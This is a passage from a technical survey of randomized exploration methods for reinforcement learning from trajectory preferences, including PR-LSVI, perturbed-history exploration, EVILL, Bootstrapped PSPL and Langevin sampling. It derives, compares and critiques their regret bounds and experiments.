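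Agrawal and colleagues also describe an equivalent procedure for the tabular case. The agent estimates transition probabilities and average rewards from its counts, adds noise to the rewards, and solves the resulting model exactly.

With many states, the agent needs a way to generalize. Zanette, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2019), in *Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration*, prove a worst-case regret bound for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in d known features φ(s,a). Tabular problems are a special case. If the transitions are linear, then for any function V of the next state, the expected value of V is also linear in φ(s,a). A regression with d coefficients is therefore enough, however many states there are. At step h the fit and the noise are

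θ̂_h = Σ_h⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢ·[rᵢ + V̄_{h+1}(s′ᵢ)], θ̄_h = θ̂_h + ξ_h, ξ_h ~ N(0, σ²Σ_h⁻¹).

The sum runs over past episodes, s′ᵢ is the next state in episode i, and V̄_{h+1} is the already perturbed value function at step h+1. The design matrix Σ_h is built from the features visited at step h, not from differences between trajectories.

This depends heavily on the features. If a linear model built on them gets rewards and transition probabilities wrong by up to ε₀, Zanette and colleagues' bound gains a term of order ε₀dH(1 + ε₀dH²) per step. With d = 10, H = 5 and ε₀ = 0.01, that expression equals 1.75, which is more than the maximum average loss of 1 per step for any policy. PR-LSVI's theorem assumes that the linear model is exact.

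In RPO's proof, one Gaussian had to outweigh one estimation error. Here there is an error and a noise term at each of H steps, and if every step had to be favorable separately, the probability would be 0.159^H, or about one in 10,000 at H = 5. Zanette and colleagues add the steps up instead. Let φ*_h be the average feature vector of the optimal policy at step h, and η_h the regression error. The sampled value of the starting state then exceeds the true optimal value by at least

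Σ_h φ*_h·(ξ_h + η_h).

This is a random walk with H steps and a drift that may be negative. If each error is at most ν‖φ*_h‖ in size, where the norm is the uncertainty measured by Σ_h, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of the total drift to ν√H·√(∑_{h=1}^H ‖φ*_h‖²). Setting σ = ν√H makes the walk's standard deviation equal to this bound, so the total is positive with probability at least 0.159 for any H.

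### Why simple clipping breaks the proof

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so where data are scarce, the value estimates can fall outside the possible range. Each step's values are used in the regression for the step before, so these errors can also distort the fits at earlier steps. The usual remedy is to clip every value to between zero and the most reward the agent could still collect. This is safe for an optimistic algorithm because its estimates and the upper limit are both above the true values, so the clipped estimates are too.

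With random noise, clipping can turn an optimistic sample into a pessimistic one. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, each state has a true value of 3, and the maximum value is 4. If the noise raises the first value to 6 and lowers the second to 1, the average is 3.5, which is optimistic. Clipping reduces the 6 to 4, so the average falls to 2.5, below the true value of 3. Clipping removes more from the high draws than from the low ones here, so the noise no longer averages to zero and the random-walk calculation fails.

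Zanette and colleagues make the cutoff depend on uncertainty instead. If ‖φ(s,a)‖ is above a threshold α_U, the agent ignores the regression and assigns the maximum possible value. If it is below a lower threshold α_L, the agent uses the perturbed regression without clipping. In between, the agent blends the two to keep the value function continuous, which another part of the proof requires. The cutoff doesn't bias the noise because the agent knows ‖φ(s,a)‖ before drawing it, and the maximum value can't be pessimistic. Once the norm is small, the regression is accurate enough that extreme values rarely occur. Agrawal and colleagues' tabular version, which they call clipping, works the same way by assigning the maximum value to pairs with few visits.

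### PR-LSVI line by line

With comparisons, the agent can't put observed rewards into the regression, so PR-LSVI learns reward and future value separately. In each round the agent

1. fits a reward vector θ̂ to the labels so far by maximum likelihood;
2. draws θ̄ from a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance σ_r²Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the design matrix of the labeled pairs;
3. works backwards from the last step, regressing the sampled value of the next state on the current features and adding Gaussian noise with covariance σ_P²Σ_h⁻¹ to the coefficients;
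4. sets Q̄_h(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ̄ + ω_h(s,a), where ω_h is the perturbed prediction of future value, or the maximum H − h where uncertainty is high;
5. runs the policy that maximizes Q̄_h in each state, and runs the previous round's policy as comparator;
6. asks for a label if sampled rewards disagree enough about the two trajectories.

The agent adds the first trajectory's transitions to its regression data whether or not it asks for a label, so it learns the dynamics from every round without asking the judge for extra labels.

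PR-LSVI is model-free because it never estimates transition probabilities, although in a tabular problem its regression amounts to planning in an estimated model. With finitely many actions and the logistic preference curve, every step runs in polynomial time. Each round recomputes the value of every next state in the data, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of rounds. According to Wu and Sun, no earlier algorithm for learning from comparisons combined polynomial running time with worst-case regret that grows more slowly than T, even in tabular problems.

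### One noise vector for the whole trajectory

The labels compare whole trajectories, but the planner needs a reward for each state and action. The agent therefore draws a single noise vector ξ = θ̄ − θ̂ and adds φ(s,a)·ξ to the reward of each state–action pair. If the summed features of two trajectories differ by x, their reward gap changes by x·ξ, a Gaussian with standard deviation σ_r‖x‖, so the noise in the gap matches the agent's uncertainty about that comparison. The agent must use the same ξ at all H steps because independent draws would not combine into x·ξ.

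In the earlier two-step problem, a planner working backwards could not maximize the optimistic bonus, which was the absolute value of the summed moves. With randomized exploration, the agent instead draws a random number z and adds z for each move up and −z for each move down. The best choice is up at both steps if z is positive and down at both if it is negative. The planner can therefore decide each step separately and still find a trajectory whose sum has the largest possible absolute value.

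The noise on a single step may never shrink. For example, if every episode begins with the same forced action, comparisons give no information about that action's reward, so its noise stays at full width. This noise doesn't affect the choice of policy because it changes every policy's value by the same amount, and the proof again measures optimism relative to the comparator.

The agent can't apply the uncertainty cutoff to rewards whose uncertainty never falls, so Wu and Sun leave the reward part of the sampled values uncapped. Their bound on these values is of order Hdγ, where γ = √(κ + B²) and B bounds the length of the true reward vector. At d = 10, H = 5 and κ about 150, the bound is roughly 600, while no true value exceeds 5. The planning noise has to cover regression errors on this larger scale, so uninformative labels also raise the bound on the regret from learning the dynamics.

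A sample is optimistic with probability at least 0.159² (about 2.5%) in each round, because the proof requires both the reward noise and the planning noise to be favorable. Adding the two noise terms before comparing them with the errors, as in the random walk, would raise this lower bound to about 7.9%.

### Asking only when the samples disagree

As in PbTS, the agent asks for a label only if two sampled rewards disagree enough, on average, about the gap between the two trajectories. The sampled rewards θ₀ and θ₁ now come from the Gaussian in line 2, and the condition is

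E |x·(θ₀ − θ₁)| > ε.

Wu and Sun suggest estimating this average by drawing many pairs (θ₀, θ₁), which works for any reward model that the agent can sample from. Sampling is unnecessary for a Gaussian, because the difference x·(θ₀ − θ₁) has standard deviation √2·σ_r‖x‖ and its average absolute value is therefore 2σ_r‖x‖/√π, or about 1.13σ_r‖x‖. The agent therefore asks about trajectory pairs whose direction x it has tested too little.

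The rule measures disagreement about the size of the reward gap, which is different from uncertainty about the label. When the samples agree that the gap is large but disagree on its exact size, as in the earlier example of 9 and 10, the rule can select a pair whose label provides almost no information.

Skipping a label adds a limited amount of error. In a round without a label, the uncertainty ‖x‖ is at most ε√π/(2σ_r), and the sampled reward vector lies within about σ_r√d of the truth. The error in predicting the gap is therefore of order ε√d per round, and at most εT√d over T rounds.

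The number of labels is also bounded. Each labeled pair has a squared norm above πε²/(4σ_r²), and these squared norms, each capped at 1, sum to at most about 2d·log T. Since σ_r² is of order γ²d, the agent asks for at most about d²γ²/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors. Wu and Sun's theorem gives a larger bound, d⁴γ⁴/ε², because rescaling the threshold in their proof multiplies the bound by d²γ². That factor is about 15,000 at d = 10 and κ = 150, but both bounds scale as 1/ε².

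### Trading regret for labels

With high probability, Wu and Sun's theorem guarantees both

Regret(T) = Õ( εT√d + d³H^(5/2)γ·√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³ ),

Labels(T) = Õ( d⁴γ⁴/ε² ).

If ε = T^(−β) with β at most 1/2, regret grows as T^(1−β) and the number of labels as T^(2β), ignoring factors other than T. PbTS has the same trade-off. At β = 1/3, both grow as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 after a million rounds.

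No algorithm can improve on these exponents for every problem. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) proves the lower bound for one-step problems, in which the learner sees a context and chooses two actions to compare. Every algorithm has regret of at least order √T on some such problem. If an algorithm's regret is at most of order T^(1−β) on all such problems, then it needs at least order T^(2β) labels on some of them.

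Two actions whose values differ by a small Δ show why. The judge prefers the better one with probability only about 1/2 + Δ/4, so identifying it takes on the order of 1/Δ² labels. With far fewer labels, a learner may well settle on the wrong action and lose about ΔT. When Δ is somewhat larger than T^(−β), this loss exceeds T^(1−β), and avoiding it takes about T^(2β) labels.

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* also gives an algorithm that uses at most order D²/Δ² labels when the best action beats all others by at least Δ, where D measures the complexity of the function class. The algorithm doesn't require Δ as an input. PR-LSVI's guarantee doesn't improve similarly when one action is clearly best.

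The factor γ in the theorem depends on a proof step that needs correcting. Wu and Sun bound a squared difference in label probabilities from below by 1/κ times the squared reward difference, but their assumption on the slope gives only 1/κ². With that correction alone, γ would be about κ instead of √κ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, where the curve is logistic, the curvature argument behind RPO applies to the same maximum-likelihood fit and gives √κ again, so the stated order holds.

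### Putting numbers into the bound

Wu and Sun don't give a numerical example, so this one uses d = 10, H = 5, κ of about 150 and ε = 1/√T, and leaves out B, constants and logarithms. The √T term is then about 690,000·√T, and the additive term is about 4 × 10¹⁵. The √T term alone falls below the trivial ceiling of 2HT = 10T after about 5 billion rounds, but the additive term keeps the whole bound above that ceiling until T is about 4 × 10¹⁴. The smallest B that lets a trajectory earn all 5 units of reward is 5, and including it raises the additive term to about 5 × 10¹⁵.

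The additive term comes from the cutoff. With the theorem's settings, α_U is about 1/43,000, and uncertainty in a direction falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits. So the agent needs about 1.9 billion visits in a direction before it gives the regression any weight there, and about 7.5 billion before it relies on the regression fully. Until it reaches the first threshold, it assigns the same future value to every action and picks the one with the highest sampled immediate reward.

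The proof allows for about 9 × 10¹⁰ steps at which the cutoff applies and adds about 43,000 units of regret to the bound for each, although no policy can lose more than 5 units in an episode. A more careful proof would probably reduce the total considerably. The calculation concerns only the guarantee. An agent with less noise and a looser cutoff might learn far sooner, but the theorem would not cover it.

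For ordinary rewards, the corresponding additive term in Zanette and colleagues' bound is of order H⁵d⁴, or about 3 × 10⁷ with the same d and H. The ceiling for a single policy exceeds this term after about 6 million episodes.

### How the bound compares with others

PR-LSVI's regret grows with d³, while the bound that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove for RPO grows with d^(3/2). The reward noise isn't responsible for the difference. In Wu and Sun's proof, learning the reward costs about d^(3/2)γ√T, which is the same order as RPO's bound when κ is larger than B². The rest comes from learning the dynamics, a cost that RPO's regret leaves out. Five factors multiply together:

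| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Range of the sampled values | Hdγ |
| Regression accuracy for every value function the agent might compute | d |
| Extra width for the random walk | √H |
| Length of the noise vector | √d |
| Sum of uncertainties over H steps and T rounds | H√(dT) |

Their product is d³H^(5/2)γ√T. With numerical rewards, the values have a range of about H instead of Hdγ, and the same multiplication gives Zanette and colleagues' leading term, d²H^(5/2)√T over T episodes. Replacing numerical rewards with comparisons therefore increases the bound by a factor of dγ, or about 120 in the example.

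Other analyses cover more than linear models. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) proved a regret bound that depends on the eluder dimensions of the transition and preference classes but not on the number of states or actions. Wu and Sun consider its algorithm intractable even in tabular problems.

In *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (2026), Mao, Fan and colleagues proved a √T bound for a broad range of function classes. Their algorithm, Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning, learns action values from trajectory comparisons. Their new complexity measure, the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension, accounts for both trajectory-level and comparison-only feedback. It is of order dH in a linear MDP.

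Mao and colleagues write the resulting regret bound with a factor of 1/κ, so their κ appears to be the smallest slope of the preference curve. With κ as the largest value of one over the slope, the bound is

Regret(T) = Õ( dH√T · max(H^(3/2), κ) ).

The bound is linear in d, which is better than for RPO or PR-LSVI. In the example, it is about 7,500·√T, roughly 90 times smaller than PR-LSVI's √T term. But the bound grows with κ instead of √κ, and under the logistic curve κ grows exponentially with H. At d = 10, PR-LSVI's √T term becomes the smaller of the two once H reaches 18, though both are very large by then.

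Mao and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient than learning from numerical rewards, but this depends on treating κ as a constant. If trajectory totals lie between 0 and 1, κ is about 5 and H^(3/2) is the larger factor from H = 3 onwards, so the claim is reasonable. If totals can reach H, κ dominates and the bound grows exponentially with episode length. A regret bound also doesn't show that an algorithm runs quickly, whereas Wu and Sun prove that PR-LSVI runs in polynomial time.

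## Perturbing the history of comparisons and refitting

RPO and PR-LSVI fit the reward and then add noise to the result. An agent can instead add the noise to its data before fitting. Each round, it makes random changes to its record of past observations, fits the reward to the changed record, and acts on that fit as if it were true. The changes move the fit a long way where data are scarce but mostly cancel out where data are plentiful. The agent doesn't have to calculate how wide the noise should be in each direction, and it can use its existing fitting software.

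### Random pseudo-rewards in bandits

Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, for a bandit with K actions, called arms, and rewards between 0 and 1. For each arm it has pulled s times, the agent generates a·s pseudo-rewards, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and averages them with the real rewards. It then pulls the arm with the highest average. It draws new pseudo-rewards each round. An arm with mean reward μ has an expected average of (μ + a/2)/(a + 1), so the pseudo-rewards don't change which arm is best in expectation.

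The agent must add enough pseudo-rewards to make up for unluckily low rewards. Suppose that a = 0.5 and that the best arm, with mean 0.7, returns 0 on both of its first two pulls, which has a 9% chance. The agent adds one pseudo-reward, so this arm's average can't exceed 1/3. If the agent has pulled another arm with mean 0.5 many times, that arm's average is close to 0.5, so the agent will almost never go back to the better arm. In general, after s pulls of an arm, the sum of its pseudo-rewards can exceed its expected value by at most as/2, while the sum of its real rewards can fall almost s below its expected value. The pseudo-rewards can always make up the difference only if a is at least 2.

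Kveton and colleagues proved that for a > 2 the expected regret over T rounds is of order √(KT·log T). The constant includes the factor exp(8/(a − 2)), which is e⁸⁰ at a = 2.1, though they think it is probably loose. They also tested the method for 10,000 rounds on each of 200 randomly chosen ten-armed problems, half with binary rewards and half with continuous ones. It did about as well as Thompson sampling with a = 1.1, but with a = 0.5 its regret grew linearly on the problems with binary rewards.

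The same approach works when arms share features. *Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2019) fits a linear model to the mixture of real rewards and pseudo-rewards, and proves regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires a, the number of pseudo-rewards per real reward, to grow in proportion to d·log T. With d = 10 and T = 10,000, the paper's formula gives an a of roughly 650. The bound avoids the extra √d in RPO's bound because it assumes a finite list of K arms, but it has an added factor of about √(log K). That would make it worse for an agent choosing among policies. In the earlier example with 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, √(log K) is about 8, while √d is about 4.5.

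For binary rewards, they add coin-flip labels to the data and refit by logistic regression. This performed well in their experiments, but they don't prove a regret bound for it. The coin flips also distort a logistic model. With one coin flip per real label, the better item in a pair whose true reward difference is 3 is labeled the winner 73% of the time instead of 95%, which corresponds to a difference of about 1. A true difference of 5 becomes 1.08, and no difference can exceed 1.10. In a linear model, by contrast, pseudo-rewards shrink every difference by the same factor.

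### When a refit is an exact posterior sample

If the judge gives numerical scores with Gaussian noise, the agent can perturb its data so that the refit is an exact draw from the posterior. Suppose the judge reports a score yᵢ = θ·xᵢ + noise for each past pair, where xᵢ is the feature difference and the noise has variance 1. If the prior on θ is Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance I/λ, the posterior is Gaussian with covariance Σ⁻¹, where Σ = λI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ is the design matrix. The posterior mean is the regularized least-squares fit θ̂ = Σ⁻¹ Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ.

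The agent now adds fresh noise zᵢ with variance 1 to each score. It also draws a vector θ′ from the prior and pulls the fit toward θ′ instead of toward zero. It minimizes

½ Σᵢ (yᵢ + zᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + (λ/2)·|θ − θ′|²,

and the solution is

θ̃ = θ̂ + Σ⁻¹ ( Σᵢ xᵢzᵢ + λθ′ ).

The first term in parentheses has covariance Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ and the second has covariance λ²·(I/λ) = λI, so together they have covariance Σ. The covariance of θ̃ is therefore Σ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹, the same as that of the posterior. The two distributions also have the same mean and are both Gaussian, so they are identical.

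Both kinds of noise are necessary. In a direction that no comparison has tested, every xᵢ has a zero component, so noise on the scores has no effect there. The posterior variance in that direction is still 1/λ, and all of it comes from θ′.

### Adding noise to binary labels

A judge who only picks a winner gives labels of 0 or 1. If the agent adds Gaussian noise to a label of 1 and gets 1.3, the Bradley–Terry model assigns no probability to that value, so the likelihood is undefined. Janz, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration via linearly perturbed loss minimisation*, show how to repair this. The loss for one comparison, the negative logarithm of its likelihood, is

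log(1 + e^u) − y·u, with u = θ·x.

This formula is still defined when y isn't 0 or 1. Replacing y with y + z subtracts z·u from the loss, and u is linear in θ, so adding noise to all the labels is equivalent to adding one random linear term to the total loss. Their algorithm, EVILL (exploration via linear loss perturbations), adds this term directly and then minimizes the loss as usual.

Janz and colleagues give the noise on each label variance a²s, where s is the slope of the preference curve at the fitted reward difference and a is now a constant that sets the overall scale. They also add a term for the prior. If the loss is close to quadratic around its minimum, the refit has covariance of about a²F⁻¹, where F is the curvature of the loss. With a = 1, this is the covariance of the usual Gaussian approximation to the posterior. Unlike RPO's noise, this noise accounts for lopsided pairs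 carrying less information than near-ties.

In their main experiment, Janz and colleagues used a logistic bandit with 120 arms to compare EVILL against a method that adds noise of constant size and against Thompson sampling from a Gaussian approximation. Over 100 repetitions of 10,000 rounds each, EVILL performed about as well as Thompson sampling. The method with constant-size noise did worse when the best arm's reward had low variance.

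Their regret bound is of order d^(3/2)·√(νT), where ν is the variance of the best arm's reward, plus the regret from a warm-up phase. Perneczky, Abeille and Janz (2026), in *Variance-sensitive Thompson sampling for generalised linear bandits, revisited*, found that both this proof and the earlier Thompson sampling proof it followed were flawed. They give a new proof for Thompson sampling, and Janz and colleagues say that adapting it recovers their stated bound. The new proof also needs a warm-up, of length at most order κd³, up to logarithms. At H = 10 and d = 10, that is about 22 million comparisons, ignoring constants. Neither result directly covers preference-based learning, because an agent in a logistic bandit earns the label itself and its regret is measured in label probabilities instead of hidden reward.

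### PSPL, exact and bootstrapped

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies refitting to comparisons between trajectories. The agent starts with N offline comparisons and then runs T episodes of its own. The paper measures simple regret, the gap in value between the best policy and the agent's final policy, so losses during those episodes don't count.

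Their model of the judge has two parameters. The first, β_J, multiplies reward differences, so a judge with β_J = 0 labels at random and one with a very large β_J almost always picks the trajectory it considers better. The second, λ_J, controls how accurately the judge knows the reward. The judge acts on a vector ϑ that differs from the true θ by Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/λ_J in each coordinate.

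In each episode, the exact form of PSPL (posterior sampling for preference learning) draws two independent models of the dynamics and reward from the posterior. It computes the best policy for each model, runs both policies, and asks the judge to compare the trajectories. After the last episode, it returns the best policy for the most probable model.

Since exact draws are impractical, Agnihotri and colleagues also propose Bootstrapped PSPL. The most probable model minimizes a loss with one term for each comparison and further terms for the prior. For each draw, the agent changes this loss at random:

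1. It keeps each online comparison, along with the transitions from that episode, with probability 0.75 and otherwise gives it weight zero.
2. It keeps each offline comparison with probability 0.6.
3. It shifts the prior on the reward by a random draw from that prior, and similarly shifts the term linking θ to ϑ.

The agent then minimizes the perturbed loss and treats the result as a posterior sample. It does this twice per episode, with independent random perturbations, to get the two models whose policies it compares. Each refit starts from the original data, so unlike an ensemble method, the agent doesn't keep a set of perturbed models from one episode to the next.

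The formula for the prior shift is correct only if the prior mean μ₀ is zero. The agent draws a shift with mean μ₀ and adds it to a prior already centered at μ₀, so the perturbed prior is centered at 2μ₀ on average. The agent does not perturb the prior on the dynamics, which is a Dirichlet distribution for each state–action pair.

### What the theorem covers

For exact PSPL, Agnihotri and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ₁, the Bayesian simple regret is at most

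√( 20·δ₂·S²AH³·ln(2TSA/δ₁) / (2T(1 + L) − L) ), where L = ln(SAH/δ₁).

The factor δ₂ shrinks exponentially as N grows. For fixed N, the bound is of order √(S²AH³/T), up to logarithms.

This theorem does not cover Bootstrapped PSPL. Like the earlier argument for exact posterior sampling, its proof works only if the true and sampled models have the same distribution given the data. A model refitted to randomly weighted data generally has a different distribution. Agnihotri and colleagues also do not show that refitted models are optimistic often enough for a proof like RPO's.

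Even for the exact version, the proof has serious gaps. It bounds the error in a policy's predicted value using only the error in the transition probabilities, and drops the error in the sampled reward. This is why κ doesn't appear in the bound, although the agent learns about the reward only from labels. Another step assumes that the expected number of visits to each state–action pair is at least 4H per episode, but an episode has only H steps.

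The exponential benefit from offline data is also doubtful. The proof counts how often each state appears in winning trajectories, subtracts how often it appears in losing ones, and treats a small difference as unlikely for any state that the best policy visits. But if every episode begins in the same state, that state appears once in each trajectory of every pair, so the difference is always zero.

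Wu and Sun's bound for PbTS gives a firmer guarantee for exact sampling. If an agent runs PbTS for T rounds and then returns one of its 2T policies at random, its expected simple regret is the Bayesian regret divided by 2T. This shrinks as 1/√T but includes the factor κ, which is missing from the PSPL theorem.

### How widely random weights spread the refits

Agnihotri and colleagues don't compare the spread of their refits with that of the posterior, but a first-order calculation can estimate how the two compare. It assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the agent has plenty of data. To keep the formulas short, it also assumes that the judge knows θ and that β_J = 1.

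Let pᵢ be the fitted probability that label i is 1. The gradient of the loss for comparison i is gᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, and the curvature of the total loss is F = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ. With this much data, the posterior covariance is about F⁻¹. Now give each comparison an independent random weight wᵢ with mean m and variance v. The gradients add up to about zero at the original fit θ̂, so the weighted gradient there is about Σᵢ (wᵢ − m)gᵢ. The weighted curvature is about mF, so the minimum moves by

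θ̃ − θ̂ ≈ −(mF)⁻¹ Σᵢ (wᵢ − m)gᵢ.

The covariance of this shift is (v/m²)·F⁻¹(Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ)F⁻¹. If the model is correct, (pᵢ − yᵢ)² averages pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the sum in the middle is about F and

covariance of the refit ≈ (v/m²)·F⁻¹.

A Bernoulli(p) weight, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, has v/m² = (1 − p)/p. A Poisson weight with mean 1, which can also be 2 or more, has v/m² = 1. The table also shows how often a sample would make up for a fit that underestimates the best policy's advantage by one or two posterior standard deviations.

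| Weights | Variance relative to posterior | Makes up for one standard deviation | Makes up for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli(0.75), online | 1/3 | 4.2% | 0.03% |
| Bernoulli(0.6), offline | 2/3 | 11% | 0.7% |
| Poisson(1) | 1 | 16% | 2.3% |

Bootstrapped PSPL therefore explores less than posterior sampling would once it has a lot of data, whereas the worst-case proof for RPO requires noise wider than the posterior. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), a dissertation that includes the same algorithm, reports that the weights were the values that maximized performance, rather than deriving them from a calculation like this one. Less spread may well be better when the agent already has good offline data. In the bandit experiments, less noise than the theory requires also worked better, until there was so little that the agent began to get stuck.

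With less data, the shifted prior makes up part of the shortfall in variance. Consider a single direction where the prior has precision λ (one over its variance) and the data have curvature F. If the weights have mean m and variance v, the refit has variance of about (vF + λ)/(mF + λ)², compared with 1/(F + λ) for the posterior. With Bernoulli(0.75) weights, the refit's variance is 78% of the posterior's when F = λ and 44% when F = 10λ, and it approaches one third as data accumulate. With Poisson(1) weights, m and v are both 1 and the two variances agree for every F. Such weights would be a natural default for an agent meant to imitate the posterior.

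Making the samples much wider than the posterior is harder. To multiply the variance by 10 with Bernoulli weights, the agent would have to keep each comparison with probability 1/11. Each refit would use about 9% of the data, and the first-order calculation may no longer be accurate.

### Untested directions and unanimous labels

Random weights add no spread in a direction that no comparison has tested, because the loss for each comparison is constant along it and reweighting a constant doesn't move the minimum. If the prior weren't shifted, every refit would give the same value in that direction, however little the agent knew about it. The shifted prior in Bootstrapped PSPL fixes this for the reward. If the prior has mean zero and treats the coordinates of θ as independent with equal variances, the refit in an untested direction is an exact draw from the prior.

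The dynamics have no such protection, because both refits rely on the same unperturbed Dirichlet prior for a state–action pair that the agent has never tried. The agent can still explore that pair if its sampled reward is high, but never because of an optimistic guess about where the action leads. In RiverSwim, for example, an agent that believes swimming upstream is very unlikely to work may need a very high sampled reward at the far end before it tries.

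A different problem is that reweighting adds too little variance when all the labels agree. The first-order calculation replaced (pᵢ − yᵢ)² with its average, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which assumes that the less likely label sometimes occurs. If every label is 1, the actual value is (1 − pᵢ)². At pᵢ = 95%, this is about 5% of the average, so the weights add only about 5% of the variance that the formula predicts. Reweighting can't produce the opposite label, so without a prior, the fitted reward difference would be infinite for any set of weights that keeps at least one comparison.

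The earlier red-squares example shows how this affects exploration. The prior is the same, but the judge now labels up to ten pairs, always preferring the trajectory with ten more red squares. The table gives the chance that a sampled θ is negative, which would make the agent avoid red squares. Bootstrapped PSPL uses its online weights, and EVILL uses a = 1 without a warm-up.

| Comparisons, all with the same label | Exact posterior | Bootstrapped PSPL | EVILL |
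|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 3.1% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 0.05% | effectively 0 |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.00005% | effectively 0 |

In Bootstrapped PSPL, almost every negative sample comes from a refit that dropped all the comparisons, leaving only the shifted prior. With n comparisons, the chance of a negative sample is about half of 0.25ⁿ, which is too high after one comparison and about 40 times too low after ten. EVILL's samples are much too confident from the start because its noise is designed for a quadratic loss, and the loss here is far from quadratic. The warm-up is meant to prevent such cases by making the fit accurate before exploration begins.

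### Tests on RiverSwim, MountainCar and generated images

Agnihotri and colleagues tested Bootstrapped PSPL on RiverSwim and on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They compared it with Dueling Posterior Sampling and with LPbRL (logistic preference-based reinforcement learning), an optimistic algorithm. For the main comparison, PSPL had 1,000 offline comparisons from a fairly reliable simulated judge, with λ_J = 50 and β_J = 10. Over five runs, it had lower simple and cumulative regret than both baselines in both environments. The results are shown only as plots.

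The comparison gave PSPL an advantage. LPbRL received no offline data, because its designers didn't specify how to use any. Dueling Posterior Sampling did use the offline data to initialize its models, but PSPL also knew the judge's two parameters. To test how much this knowledge mattered, Agnihotri and colleagues gave PSPL wrong values for each parameter. PSPL performed worse as the error grew, but still outperformed the baselines. It also outperformed them when the simulated judge always picked the trajectory it considered better, instead of choosing at random according to the model. As expected, regret fell when there were more offline comparisons or when the judge was more reliable.

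PSPL also outperformed DPO (direct preference optimization) and IPO (identity preference optimization), two methods that train a policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. This suggests that collecting new comparisons helped, but not that the random perturbations did, because an agent that refits the unperturbed loss every episode would also collect new data. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report a comparison with such an agent. They also don't compare the refits with accurate posterior samples, although a long run of a standard sampler could probably provide these for RiverSwim, which has only 12 state–action pairs.

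The largest experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 human choices between pairs of images generated from the same text prompt. A trajectory in this experiment is the sequence of 50 steps a diffusion model takes to turn random noise into an image. Agnihotri and colleagues used 50,000 of the human preferences as offline data and ran 100,000 episodes for each cluster of similar prompts, with images reduced to 128 × 128 pixels. A program supplied the online labels, using a weighted average of two automatic image-quality scores. Over five runs, PSPL's final images scored higher on this same average than those of Dueling Posterior Sampling. Training took about 3.7 hours for PSPL and 3.5 hours for Dueling Posterior Sampling.

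This experiment provides little evidence about random reweighting. At each step, a small neural network output a mean and a standard deviation for the noise prediction, and the agent explored by sampling from that Gaussian rather than by refitting a reward to reweighted comparisons. Agnihotri and colleagues describe this as analogous to the perturbed refit, but the spread of such a network's output need not match uncertainty about what the judge prefers. The reward model also had only three features, and one of them, the fraction of steps completed, has the same total for every trajectory and so cancels out of every comparison. With two features left, the agent could have computed the reward posterior on a grid of a million points and sampled from it almost exactly.

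## Langevin sampling of a reward model

When there are too many features for a grid, an agent can use Langevin sampling, which needs only the gradient of the log-posterior. The agent can compute this gradient in one pass over the comparisons, however many features there are. It starts from a reward vector, repeatedly moves it a small step toward rewards that explain the labels better, and adds random noise at each step. The noise keeps the vector from settling at the best fit. After enough steps, the vector is approximately a random draw from the posterior.

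### The update and its gradient

Let U(θ) be the negative log-posterior. For a linear reward with prior density p₀, feature differences xᵢ and labels yᵢ, it is

U(θ) = −log p₀(θ) + Σᵢ [ log(1 + e^(θ·xᵢ)) − yᵢ·(θ·xᵢ) ],

up to a constant that doesn't affect the gradient. The Langevin update is

θ ← θ − h∇U(θ) + √(2h)·ξ,

where h is the step size and ξ is a fresh vector of independent standard normal numbers. A single comparison contributes

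(σ(θ·x) − y)·x

to the gradient. If the current θ gave the judge's choice a probability of 95%, the comparison pushes θ toward that choice by only 0.05hx. If θ gave it 5%, the push is 19 times as large.

The noise must have variance 2h so that a density proportional to e^(−U) stays unchanged. In a cloud of many independent copies of θ with density q, the gradient steps carry copies toward lower U, a flow of −q∇U, and the noise spreads copies from crowded regions into sparse ones, a flow of −∇q. When q is proportional to e^(−U), ∇q equals −q∇U, so the two flows cancel everywhere and q stops changing. With noise of variance h, they would cancel when q is proportional to e^(−2U), which is too narrow.

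In the red-squares example, where the judge preferred a trajectory with ten more red squares, the gradient is θ − 10/(1 + e^(10θ)). With h = 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14 per step. At θ = −0.5 the gradient step moves θ up by 0.10, while at θ = 1 it moves θ down by only 0.01. The iterates leave negative values quickly but spread widely over positive ones, which reproduces the lopsided posterior that no Gaussian can match.

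### How the step size distorts the samples

The flows cancel exactly only when h is infinitely small. With any real step size the samples are biased, and a Gaussian posterior shows by how much. Take a single unknown whose posterior has mean 0 and precision λ. (In this section λ is one over the posterior variance, not the regularizer in the design matrix.) Then ∇U = λθ, and the update becomes

θ ← (1 − hλ)θ + √(2h)·ξ.

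If θ has variance v before a step, it has variance (1 − hλ)²v + 2h afterwards. The variance settles where the two are equal:

v = 2h / (1 − (1 − hλ)²) = 1 / (λ(1 − hλ/2)).

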